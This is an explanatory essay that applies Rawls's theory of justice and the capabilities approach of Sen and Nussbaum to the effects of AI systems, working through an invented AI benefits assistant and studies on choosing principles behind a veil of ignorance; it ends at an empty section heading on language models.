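# Capabilities and distributive justice as standards for judging the effects of AI on people

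## What must a standard of justice settle before it can judge a technology?

Distributive justice concerns how people share benefits and burdens. Philosophers developed theories of it with taxes, schools, wages and welfare in mind. An AI system that decides claims, screens job applicants or changes which jobs exist also shifts benefits and burdens, so the same theories bear on it. Two of these theories are common starting points. John Rawls judged a society's main institutions by how they share out rights, opportunities, income and wealth, with priority for the least advantaged. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be.

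An invented case will show what a standard of justice has to settle. Ten thousand people a year claim benefits from a city. They used to apply at a counter, and all waited four weeks for a decision. The city replaces the office with an AI assistant that interviews claimants through a phone app, collects their documents and decides their claims. Nine thousand people now get a decision in one week. The other thousand have no smartphone, read poorly, or have an unusual claim that the assistant cannot match to a familiar pattern. Their papers go by post to a small back office and take ten weeks. The eligibility rules and benefit rates have not changed, the city backdates every payment to the day of the claim, and the new system costs a fifth less than the old office.

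People who agree on all the facts about a technology can still disagree about whether its effects are just, because the question has five parts and they may be answering different ones. According to *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns 2011), a theory of distributive justice needs at least a metric and a distributive rule. Judging a particular technology also requires a scope, a baseline and a duty-bearer.

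### Five questions in one

The metric is what a theory counts when it compares how well off people are. If the city counts money, nobody has lost anything, because every claimant ends the year with the sum they would have had before. Suppose it counts satisfaction instead, and a survey finds the thousand slow claimants fairly content because they never expected much from a benefits office. Sen distrusted this kind of evidence because people get used to hardship. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, someone who is very sick may sincerely report that their health is fine. If the city counts what claimants can do during the ten weeks, such as pay the rent on time, buy medicine, or get through a claim without asking a nephew to read the letters, then a thousand people have lost something serious, even though their legal right to claim is intact.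 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a similar case, in which nobody would stop a person from voting, but they live 200 kilometres from the polling station and have no transport.

The distributive rule states which distribution of the metric is just. Hold the metric fixed at weeks of waiting and change only the rule:

- Under a rule that adds everything up, the assistant is a large improvement, since total waiting falls from 40,000 weeks to 19,000.
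- Under equality it is a step back, because people who all waited four weeks now wait either one or ten.
- Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, it fails, since the longest wait rises from four weeks to ten.
- Under a sufficiency rule, where what matters is that everyone has enough, the result depends on where the line falls. If "enough" means a decision within twelve weeks, nobody falls short. If it means six, a thousand people do.

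Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can't judge the assistant without specifying how much more. The fast group gains 27,000 weeks in all and the slow group loses 6,000, so the assistant fails only if a week lost at the slow end counts more than four and a half times as much as a week gained at the fast end. Maximin, which gives strict priority to the worst-off, doesn't require choosing a weight, but Sen (1979) pointed out in *Equality of What?* that it ignores how many people lose and how much. It would rule out the assistant even if a million people gained and one person lost.

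A theory's scope is the range of practices and people it covers. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure, his name for a society's major institutions taken together, and he expressly left out the case of someone allotting goods to particular people known by name. On that reading, one should judge the whole system of taxes and benefits to which the assistant belongs, not the assistant alone, and the verdict may then reverse. If the city spends its savings on higher benefit rates for the poorest claimants, many of the slow thousand could end the year better off despite the wait.

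Whom a theory covers matters as much. Rawls worked out his principles for citizens whose needs and capacities fall within a normal range, and left severe disability for a later extension. Robeyns, by contrast, sums up the scope of the capabilities approach as "justice applies everywhere", so it covers people in any country, and social customs as well as institutions. A severely disabled claimant, or a refugee whose papers fit no category, is the sort of person likely to end up in the ten-week queue.

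The baseline is the alternative we compare the result with. Now suppose the thousand still wait four weeks, as they always did. Compared with the old office, nobody loses and nine thousand people gain. But the city might also have been able to keep a counter open two mornings a week, for a tenth of the savings, and answer those thousand people in two weeks. Compared with that design, the new system makes them wait twice as long to save a little money. The old office is a tempting baseline for anyone selling or defending a new system, because almost anything looks good compared with a bad enough predecessor.

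Rawls's benchmark is an imagined starting point at which everyone has equal shares. He saw that it could not settle much by itself, since there are indefinitely many ways for everyone to do better than equality, and a further principle is needed to choose among them. Sen came to doubt the value of describing a perfectly just society at all. The working paper *Sen's Modest Justice* summarises his complaint that theories like Rawls's outline a distant ideal, when people need a way to compare the reforms they could actually carry out. A city council would have to think about its assistant in a similar way.

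The duty-bearer is whoever must put an injustice right. In the invented case it could be the city, the company that built the assistant, a national government that cut the city's grant, or the neighbours. Suppose volunteers at the public library start sitting with claimants and typing for them, and the ten-week waits disappear. If the city has the duty to make its services usable, it is still at fault, because the volunteers are doing its work out of kindness. If the duty falls on the community as a whole, the volunteers have met it and no injustice remains. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice* leans toward the wider view. Its example is a network of Dutch volunteers who read to the young children of immigrant families at home, which narrows a gap in schooling without government action. Writers on capabilities have said little else about duties. Robeyns counts this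 as a gap and cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that obligation belongs at the centre of any account of justice.

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) try a similar exercise on a real system in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*. They ask how designers would build COMPAS, software that estimates for American judges how likely an offender is to reoffend, under six conceptions of justice. Under the one they label capitalist, a just distribution is whatever a free market produces, so the software would stop predicting and put a price on release, much as the American bail system already does. Under the socialist conception, which distributes goods by need, the designers would start from what detention interrupts, such as a person's job and home. They distinguish the conceptions by what goods are distributed, to whom and on what basis, which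 roughly corresponds to metric, scope and rule. They leave out baseline and duty-bearer, which may matter most for a system already in use because they determine what someone has to do next.

### Three neighbouring questions

A claim about total benefit doesn't show how that benefit is distributed. The city could truthfully report that the average wait has dropped from 4 weeks to 1.9 and that the service costs less, but both figures would be the same whichever claimants did the waiting. Utilitarians do judge a distribution by a total, because they think the best arrangement is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Even they would first want to convert weeks into well-being, since ten weeks without money may hurt far more than ten times as much as one. Rawls rejected this approach altogether. He wrote that leaving some people with a smaller share so that others can do well may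 be convenient but is not just.

Non-discrimination at the point of decision means treating like cases alike. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka trace the idea to Aristotle and note that it does not require equal shares. The assistant could pass any test of this kind, for example by returning the same answer for two files that differ only in the claimant's sex. The thousand would still wait ten weeks, because their trouble starts before there is a complete file to compare. Conversely, an assistant that demanded extra documents from people with foreign names but still answered everyone within the week would hardly change who gets what, yet those people would have a serious grievance. Sen used equal pay to illustrate the distinction. A woman who does the same job as the men can demand the same wage because the work is the same, whether or not the lower wage would leave her worse off than they are. He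 argued that claims like hers rest on information that measures of well-being and of goods do not fully capture.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, including whether claimants get reasons and a chance to appeal. Someone whom the assistant correctly refuses, with no explanation or appeal, has a procedural complaint even though the distribution is just. Procedural fairness can also conflict with distributive justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Sen. Women generally outlive men in the same circumstances, for largely biological reasons, so if equal prospects of a long life were all that mattered, hospitals should favour men. Sen thought this would override a claim to fair treatment that matters in its own right, so he did not want equality of capability to be the only test.

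### Rawls, Sen and Nussbaum

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, *Political Liberalism* in 1993 and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* in 2001. He opposed utilitarianism, then the leading systematic theory in English-language moral philosophy. He argued that people who regard one another as equals would hardly agree to a principle that could lower some people's life prospects merely to raise the total for everyone. He instead proposed equal basic liberties and a rule that allows social and economic inequalities only where they benefit the least advantaged.

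Amartya Sen (born 1933) is an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998. He introduced the idea of capability in a lecture at Stanford in May 1979, and his main books on it are *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), *Development as Freedom* (1999) and *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He was reacting against two ways of measuring advantage. He argued that utility measures only a person's mental response to their situation, while Rawls's primary goods (all-purpose means such as income and rights) leave out what those goods do for the person. Sen imagined a disabled man who cannot get about but has an ordinary income and a cheerful temperament, so neither measure shows him to be deprived.

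Martha Nussbaum (born 1947), an American philosopher, turned Sen's idea into a theory of what governments must guarantee, chiefly in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She added a notion of human dignity, a threshold and a specific list of capabilities, as she explains in *Creating Capabilities* (2011). She does not assess the overall quality of life in a society, because she does not want the theory to depend on one complete account of what is valuable. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she described her subject as "a minimum threshold conception of justice", with ten areas in which people must have real opportunities.

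### A metric and a full package

Set against the five questions, the three thinkers turn out to offer different amounts of theory.

| | Rawls | Sen | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Primary goods | Capabilities, which the people concerned select by public reasoning | Ten central capabilities |
| Distributive rule | Equal liberties, then priority for the least advantaged | No single rule | A threshold for everyone in each capability |
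| Scope | The basic structure of a liberal democratic society | Institutions and social practices anywhere | All human beings, in every nation |
| Baseline | Equal shares of primary goods | Other reforms within reach | The threshold itself |
| Duty-bearer | The society's basic institutions | Largely open | Governments, with little further detail |

The parts of Rawls's theory support one another, whereas the capabilities approach is basically an answer to the question in the top row. Robeyns, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Richard Arneson, likens a theory of justice to an engine in which capabilities are a single part, and adds that nobody can rank two cars by looking only at their wheels. Nussbaum answers more of the table's questions than Sen does, but even her theory leaves open what justice requires once everyone is above the threshold.

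The two theories compete only in part. Sen said explicitly that an index of capabilities could be combined with different rules, such as equalising capabilities, giving priority to whoever has least, or maximising the sum. Someone could therefore keep Rawls's priority for the least advantaged but replace his metric with Sen's. Someone else could add up capabilities and approve of the benefits assistant because of the nine thousand. The sharpest conflict over that case is about the metric, specifically whether justice must count ten weeks of being unable to pay the rent as a loss when the money eventually arrives in full.

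## What does Rawls's theory require of a society?

Rawls judges the basic structure of a society by two principles. He defended them by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own place in society. This defense is separate from what the principles require.

### Two principles in a fixed order

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, gave the principles their final wording. The liberty principle gives every person the same claim to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties" that is compatible with the same scheme for everyone else, and nobody may cancel that claim. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions "open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity" and are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". The latter condition is called the difference principle.

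Rawls lists the basic liberties as freedom of thought and conscience, the right to vote and take part in politics, freedom of association, the integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. His earlier wording gave everyone "the most extensive" scheme of liberties, but he dropped that phrase after criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The later wording does not require anyone to maximise liberty in general. The list leaves out the right to own factories and unlimited freedom of contract, so a government can tax and regulate business without infringing a basic liberty.

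Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Removing legal barriers is not enough to achieve this. A society also needs good schools for everyone and limits on concentrated wealth. Rawls admitted that no society can fully achieve this while families raise children, since even the willingness to make an effort depends on a happy home. He also thought the ideal incomplete, because a society could correct for the luck of being born rich and still let the equally arbitrary luck of being born gifted determine people's incomes. The difference principle is his response to both problems.

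Rawls ranks the basic liberties first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle, and a gain under a lower principle can't make up for a loss under a higher one. Suppose the city offered a tenth more in benefits to any claimant who gave up the vote in city elections. The liberty principle would forbid the offer even if every claimant gladly accepted and the poorest ended up with more money. In Rawls's own examples, a government may not deny a group the vote because the group would block policies that growth requires, or exempt students from conscription to encourage useful skills. Fair opportunity likewise takes priority over the difference principle. Rawls thought groups kept out of high office would have a just complaint even if excluding them made everyone richer, because doing demanding work well is one of the main human goods.

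The priority of liberty is not quite absolute. A society may limit one basic liberty to protect another, as when campaign finance rules restrict some political speech so that poorer citizens have a fair chance of influencing elections. Rawls also gave liberty priority only in conditions where free institutions could survive if people had the will to support them, though he denied that this takes great wealth. In a footnote, he allowed that a principle guaranteeing basic needs might come before all the others, to the extent that people must have those needs met to understand and use their rights. That principle may support the thousand slow claimants more strongly than anything in the main text, because ten weeks without money for food could violate it even when the full sum arrives later.

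### Primary goods and the least advantaged

Primary goods are Rawls's metric, and the list in *Justice as Fairness* has five entries:

- the basic rights and liberties;
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from;
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, such as the public recognition that all citizens have equal rights.

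All of these are means to many different ends. A monk, a concert pianist and a property developer will disagree about what makes a life go well, and a state that measured advantage by one of their standards would be taking sides. But all three have a use for legal rights, open careers and some money. In 1971 Rawls described primary goods as things any rational person wants, whatever else they want. He later defined them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life. Under the later definition, a monk who wants no money is not a counterexample, because the list no longer depends on what he wants.

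Rawls also chose primary goods because citizens can check who has them. Anyone can look up who may vote or what a cleaner earns, but there is no agreed way to compare the happiness of two strangers. For the same reason, his list includes the social bases of self-respect rather than the feeling itself. His theory also requires little measurement. Once we know which group is worst off, we only have to ask which arrangement gives that group the best bundle of goods, not how much worse off it is than the others. Sen objected that this simple measure leaves out what people can do with their goods.

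In the simplest version of the theory, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations in a society where everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunities. Rawls suggested counting either everyone with roughly the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median. He conceded that any line would be somewhat arbitrary.

Rawls compared people's expectations over a complete life. A medical student living on loans is poor this year but not among the least advantaged. By the same reasoning, a delayed payment that later arrives in full hardly changes a claimant's position. Rawls also thought it a mistake to demand that every transaction be just when viewed alone. Losing a home during the delay is different, because it could lower a claimant's prospects for decades.

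The least advantaged are not a fixed set of people. Rawls discussed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which India in 1800 has three possible constitutions. The first gives Indians and British 100 units of primary goods each. The second gives Indians 120 and British 110, and the third gives Indians 115 and British 140. The difference principle selects the third, because its worst-off group has 115, compared with 110 under the second. Indians could protest that they would do better under the second. Rawls answered that the principle protects whoever is worst off, and that nobody can invoke it on behalf of a particular people. He made an exception for societies that assign unequal rights or opportunities by race or sex. Such an inequality must also be judged from the disadvantaged group's standpoint, and it is just only if it benefits that group and its members could accept it.

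### The greatest benefit

The difference principle requires more than that the poor gain something from inequality, though readers often think this is enough. An invented example of four economies, all with the same liberties and opportunities, shows how much more it requires. The figures are lifetime expectations of primary goods.

| Economy | Least advantaged | More advantaged | Verdict under the difference principle |
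|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | Everyone could do better |
| Small gap | 14 | 20 | Just, though not the best |
| Wide gap | 17 | 32 | Perfectly just |
| Very wide gap | 15 | 60 | Unjust |

A defender of inequality has to show that no feasible arrangement would do more for the people at the bottom. It isn't enough that the poor gain when the rich get richer, which is the usual defence of trickle-down growth. In the economy with the very wide gap, the poor have 50% more than under equal shares, but the economy is still unjust because they could have had 17 with a narrower gap. The economy with the small gap falls short in a milder way. The advantages of the better off help the poor there, but larger ones would help more. Rawls considered it worse for inequality to go past the point that is best for the poor than to stop short of it.

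Rawls acknowledged that it is hard to know which arrangements are feasible. He left the difference principle out of what he called the constitutional essentials, the matters a society must settle before ordinary politics can start, partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether an economy satisfies it. He did include a social minimum that covers basic needs. The difference principle doesn't require endless growth, since a society that stopped accumulating capital could satisfy it as long as the remaining inequalities benefited the least advantaged.

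The difference principle differs from plain maximin. The benefits assistant fails plain maximin, but this doesn't mean it fails the difference principle, which applies to lifetime shares of primary goods rather than weeks in one queue. Applied to income alone, maximin would also justify taking away everyone's vote if that raised the lowest wage, which the liberty principle rules out. Another reason Rawls avoided the name "maximin" is that economists use it for a cautious way of choosing under uncertainty, and he did not want his case to seem to rest on an extreme fear of risk.

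The difference principle sets no limit on the size of the gap between top and bottom. One objection is that it would let the top gain a thousand units if that were the only way for the bottom to gain one. Rawls replied that such cases are very unlikely where the prior principles hold, because if everyone has a fair chance of an education, many people will compete for the well-paid jobs and bring the pay down. This is a prediction about economies, and he had no further principle to fall back on if it proved false. He came close to admitting this in a note about doctors, where he wrote that if competition failed to restrain their incomes, society would have to look for the causes and fix them, and might even have to reconsider the difference principle.

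### Background justice and publicity

Rawls had two reasons for judging the basic structure first. One is that people grow up inside it, and it affects which talents they develop and which ambitions seem realistic to them. The other is that many fair transactions can add up to an unfair result. Here Rawls was arguing against a view he found in John Locke and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, that any outcome is just if it came about through honest exchanges from a just starting point.

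Suppose the company behind the benefits assistant wins an open tender in one city and then in two hundred more. It bribes nobody, and every city is pleased with its contract. Thirty years later the founders' children own several newspapers and pay for most election campaigns, and gifted children from poor families can't get into the schools that lead to good jobs. Although nobody did anything wrong, people no longer have the equal political influence and fair opportunity that made the early contracts fair.

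Contract law can't prevent this, because it applies to one agreement at a time. Rawls therefore wanted a second set of rules to preserve what he called background justice, such as taxes on inheritance, equal access to education, and limits on private money in politics. He compared them to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams get the first pick of new players so that the league stays competitive. Nozick had objected that maintaining a pattern of distribution requires constantly interfering in people's lives. Rawls answered that people know the tax rules in advance and can plan around them. When the background rules are in place and everyone follows them, whatever distribution results is just, and nobody has to keep track of individual fortunes.

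The boundary of the basic structure is less clear. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, describes a dispute between philosophers who include only institutions with legal power to coerce and others who include any institution with a profound effect on people's lives. Rawls's remarks support both accounts. Under the narrow account, the company in the example is only subject to the rules of a just society, while under the broad account the principles might apply to it directly.

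The rules must also be public. Rawls defined a well-ordered society as one in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice, the main institutions generally satisfy those principles, and people know that both are true. A policy that works only as long as the public misunderstands it fails this condition, however good its results. Rawls also expected citizens to learn to think of themselves and others as equals by seeing institutions treat them that way and understanding the reasons. Publicity is one reason he wanted simple principles, because a more exact measure of advantage that only specialists could apply would give citizens no common way to judge their institutions.

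### Why a generous welfare state is not enough

Many readers of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) concluded that Rawls was defending capitalism with generous benefits. He blamed himself for the misunderstanding and later compared five types of regime in *Justice as Fairness*. He rejected laissez-faire capitalism, Soviet-style state socialism and welfare-state capitalism. He accepted liberal socialism, in which firms are publicly owned but compete in markets, and property-owning democracy, a term he borrowed from the economist James Meade.

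Welfare-state capitalism and property-owning democracy both allow private ownership of businesses. A welfare state lets the market run and then transfers income to people who end up in need. A property-owning democracy spreads capital, education and skills widely at the start, so that fewer people need a transfer later. Rawls objected that a welfare state can guarantee everyone a decent minimum while a small class controls the economy and, through it, much of politics. He feared that some people would then come to depend on benefits permanently and take no part in public life. He wanted the least advantaged to be people who are owed a fair return for their cooperation, not objects of pity.

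The benefits office in the invented city belongs to the repair stage. Even a property-owning democracy would need one, since people will still fall ill and lose jobs, but Rawls would have asked why ten thousand people a year have to apply. A weakness of his comparison is that he judged each regime by its ideal description, reasoning that a regime won't achieve a value it doesn't aim at, and didn't try to show that the policies of a property-owning democracy would work. His argument succeeds against the stated aims of the welfare state, but it is little help in judging whether an actual country would do better by trying to spread ownership or by raising benefits.

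### Cohen on high pay for the talented

The best-known challenge to the difference principle from the left came from G. A. Cohen, who accepted the principle but denied that it justifies the inequalities Rawls thought it did. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, began with the British budget of 1988, which cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Its defenders argued that talented people would work harder for higher rewards and that the poor would benefit. Cohen granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that the poor need the inequality only because the talented choose to produce less without it. He compared the talented to a kidnapper who tells parents that they won't get their child back unless they pay. That may be true, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify his demand, because he is the one who makes it true.

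Cohen's main example is a doctor who could get a hospital post at £40,000 a year. She believes that about £15,000 would cover everything the job requires, including compensation for its special burdens. If she sincerely believes that inequalities harming the badly off are unjust, Cohen asked, how can she take the other £25,000, which could go to people who need it? He distinguished two readings of the difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality is acceptable if the poor would be worse off without it, given how the talented have decided to behave. On the strict reading, it is acceptable only if the poor would need it whatever people decided. Cohen argued that citizens who really believed in the principle would follow the strict reading in their own lives. He accepted extra pay for unpleasant work, but thought a just society would need an ethos, a shared sense of fairness that limits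 how much people ask for, which no government can create by legislation alone.

The doctor might say that justice lets her look after her own interests to some extent. Cohen was willing to allow this, but he pointed out that it would not support the lax reading, because there is no reason why the income permitted by a reasonable balance between her interests and other people's should match what the market pays her after tax.

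A defender of Rawls can point to the separate tasks that *Justice as Fairness* gives institutions and individuals. The basic structure secures background justice, and within it people are free to pursue their own ends and to choose what work they do and how hard they work. The priority of liberty means that nobody may force a doctor into a post. Rawls also held that a public conception of justice needs clear rules, and a tax schedule is a clearer rule than "ask for no more than you need."

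The appeal to liberty fails, since Cohen did not propose to force anyone. He asked what a just person would do with the freedom she has. The point about clear rules is stronger. Nobody can tell from outside whether the doctor would really have worked for £30,000, and she may not know herself, so citizens could not easily tell whether their society was just. Still, people hold one another to many norms that can't be checked exactly, such as doing a fair share of the housework. If open competition shrank high salaries, as Rawls expected, the two philosophers would differ less in practice, but that wouldn't settle the argument. As Cohen noted, the inequalities would then be small only because talent happened to be plentiful, and the lax principle would permit large ones wherever talent was scarce.

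## Would people favour the worst-off if they did not know their own place?

Cohen accepted the difference principle and argued about what it demands. Rawls defended it largely by imagining people who choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it.

### The original position

Rawls called this choice the original position. The parties must agree, once and for all, on principles for the basic structure of their society, choosing from a list of conceptions of justice that includes Rawls's two principles and versions of utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know general facts about psychology, economics and biology, and know that they have an interest in being free to form and revise their own plans. The veil of ignorance hides whatever would let them bargain for an advantage, such as their class, race,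 sex, talents, religion and idea of a good life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the need for the veil by comparing Rawls with John Locke. In Locke's version of the social contract, everyone knows who they are. Locke assumed that women, and men without enough property, would agree to give up their political rights to gain the benefits of living under a government. Rawls wanted a starting point so fair that whatever people agreed to there would be fair too.

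The veil of ignorance stops a rich person from choosing principles that suit the rich. People behind it could still gamble on being rich, so Rawls also had to show that gambling would be unreasonable.

### Why Rawls expected caution

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions, as Rawls pointed out. Suppose one option pays either nothing or a million dollars, while another pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar. Maximin selects the second, because a millionth of a dollar is more than nothing. Rawls agreed that the rule becomes irrational once such cases are extreme enough.

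He argued that maximin is reasonable when three conditions hold together, and that the original position meets them to a high degree:

- The chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities. The parties don't know how many people in their society are poor, or even what kinds of society are possible. They must also be able to justify their choice to their descendants, who will live with the result.
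- The chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Rawls thought his principles secured a satisfactory minimum, and that people who put their basic liberties first would not risk them for more money.
- The alternatives include outcomes that one can hardly accept. A principle of maximising utility might justify serfdom, or at least serious losses of liberty, if the total gain were large enough.

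The second and third conditions support equal liberties much better than they support the difference principle. A society could guarantee everyone's liberties and a decent minimum income, then maximise the average above that minimum. Nobody in it would face an intolerable life, so the third condition would no longer hold. Rawls conceded this in *Justice as Fairness*, where he gave up the appeal to maximin when comparing his principles with this arrangement. He relied instead on considerations such as reciprocity between the better and worse off, and admitted that the result was less decisive.

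Rawls also appealed to what he called the strains of commitment. The parties are making an agreement for life, so they shouldn't agree to anything they could not honour if they turned out to be at the bottom. Under average utility, a poor person may have to accept a worse life so that people who are already better off can have more. Rawls thought this was too much to ask. Under the difference principle, a talented person may earn less than under another system, but that person is still among the better off.

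### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device in the 1950s, before *A Theory of Justice*, and reached a different conclusion. He asked what a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Such a person would maximise their expected utility, which with equal chances is the society's average utility. His argument therefore leads to average utilitarianism.

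Two hypothetical societies each have three groups of equal size and the same liberties and opportunities. The groups have 10, 50 and 100 units in society P, and 30, 35 and 40 in society Q. The average is higher in P (53.3 against 35), but the worst-off group has more in Q (30 against 10). If the units measure well-being, Harsanyi would choose P, and someone following maximin would choose Q.

If the units are thousands of dollars, Harsanyi must first convert them into well-being, because an extra thousand matters more to a poor person. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, P still ranks higher, though by much less. If each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, Q ranks higher. Harsanyi can therefore agree with Rawls about many distributions of income without giving the worst-off any special priority.

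Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked maximin with everyday examples. In one, someone in New York has a choice between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Someone following maximin would stay in New York because the plane might crash. Harsanyi also argued that a person who considers only the worst outcome behaves as if it were nearly certain, and he saw no reason for anyone behind the veil to believe that.

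Rawls had answers to both points. He never recommended maximin for choosing a job, where people have a fair idea of the odds. Behind the veil they don't know the odds, which is different from knowing that the odds are equal, so Harsanyi's chooser has no basis for assigning equal probabilities. The 10 in society P might also be a life that nobody could accept, and then a chance of getting 100 doesn't make up for it. But if 10 is already a comfortable life, the second and third conditions fail, and choosing Q looks overcautious.

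Whether the chooser may assume equal odds is partly a moral question. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different ideals. Harsanyi models impersonality by assuming equal chances, which merges everyone's utility into one sum. Rawls refuses to assign probabilities because he is modelling reciprocity between separate people, each of whom must be able to accept the result.

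In the benefits assistant example, a claimant who knows only that they will be one of the ten thousand has a 90% chance of waiting one week and a 10% chance of waiting ten. Rawls's first condition fails here because the odds are known, so his argument for maximin can't rule out the assistant. Under Harsanyi's approach, the assistant would be acceptable unless long waits did far more harm per week than short ones.

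### Student groups and the income floor

Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted what people would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested these predictions on groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed four principles and tried to agree unanimously on one: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The group's choice determined a set of payoffs, and in most of the experiments each student received one of them at random.

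Of the 81 groups that made a choice, one maximised the lowest income and ten maximised the average. About 78% chose to maximise the average subject to a floor on the lowest income. Suppose the earlier example also included a society R with 25, 45 and 80, and so an average of 50. A group that insisted on a floor of 20 would reject P and then prefer R to Q.

The students' discussions explain the pattern. They worried about people starving, but they also thought a high floor would discourage work and wanted to keep the chance of earning a lot. The result was similar in communist Poland, in Manitoba under a socialist provincial government and in Reagan's United States. This is strong evidence against Rawls's prediction about the difference principle, at least for students dividing small sums. It is weaker evidence against his theory, because the random draw resembled Harsanyi's lottery and the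 students had far less at stake than people choosing principles that would shape their whole lives.

The veil also worked better for choosing a principle than for setting the height of the floor. The students' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose, but their attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation in how high it set the floor. Polish groups set the floor at about $19,700 a year on average, compared with $10,000 to $11,000 at the North American sites. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated the amount as a matter for bargaining and did not think it undermined their result. But the amount determines what someone at the bottom would have to live on, and one group chose a floor of $2,000, which protects almost nobody.

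Rawls later softened his position. In the introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he still preferred the difference principle but accepted that a reasonable liberal conception of justice could instead guarantee a minimum and improve general well-being above it.

### An AI assistant behind the veil

Gabriel (*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, 2020) proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI systems. He suggested that people behind it would lean towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles for sharing AI's benefits. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 UK residents and analysed data from 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test.

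Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a small bonus. Their fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to some of the harvests. The participant chose the assistant's rule, which was either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. The second rule helped the players with the best fields, because the assistant could harvest more there. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but only participants in study 4 knew this.

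| Study | Version | Participants analysed | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Live game with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the people who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, about 72% of those behind the veil would do so. The odds ratio of 9.3 comes from a small sample and has a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies give better estimates of the effect.

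After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose there. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a good field and would have gained by switching. Among these people, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their place. Weidinger and colleagues took this as support for Rawls's view that people continue to endorse what they choose behind the veil. Some of the gap probably reflects who was in each group, since many people who knew they had a poor field would have chosen the rule only because it helped them. Participants also only said what they would do in the extra round, so keeping their rule had no consequences for them.

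The evidence is mixed on whether people behind the veil chose out of fairness or to insure themselves against a bad field. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. The size of this gap is misleading, because participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just picked the rule for helping the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. The low stakes are better evidence against insurance, since the harvest bonus was at most £1.50 and few people are seriously afraid of losing that. However, the effect in study 4 persisted when there were no other people to be fair to.

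Study 5 casts doubt on the idea that the veil alone changes minds. Participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but without the words "most disadvantaged" the veil's effect was too small to detect. Those words may have helped people understand the choice or hinted at the right answer. With 196 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

Even a robust effect would not vindicate the difference principle, because people could have other reasons for choosing the option that helped the worst-off. A prioritarian might choose it, as might a sufficientarian who thought the players with poor fields had too little. The paper calls this option prioritarian but also describes it as maximising the minimum, which is a different rule. Participants had only two options, so they could not choose a guaranteed minimum with as many trees as possible above it. Most of Frohlich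 and Oppenheimer's groups preferred a principle of this kind, and Weidinger and colleagues recommended testing such mixtures.

They also called for tests in other countries, but there still seem to be no replications of the AI experiment outside the United Kingdom. Older experiments on justice in Poland, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines produced broadly similar results. *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy* nevertheless treats it as an open question whether judgments about justice are stable across societies.

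### Language models as impartial choosers

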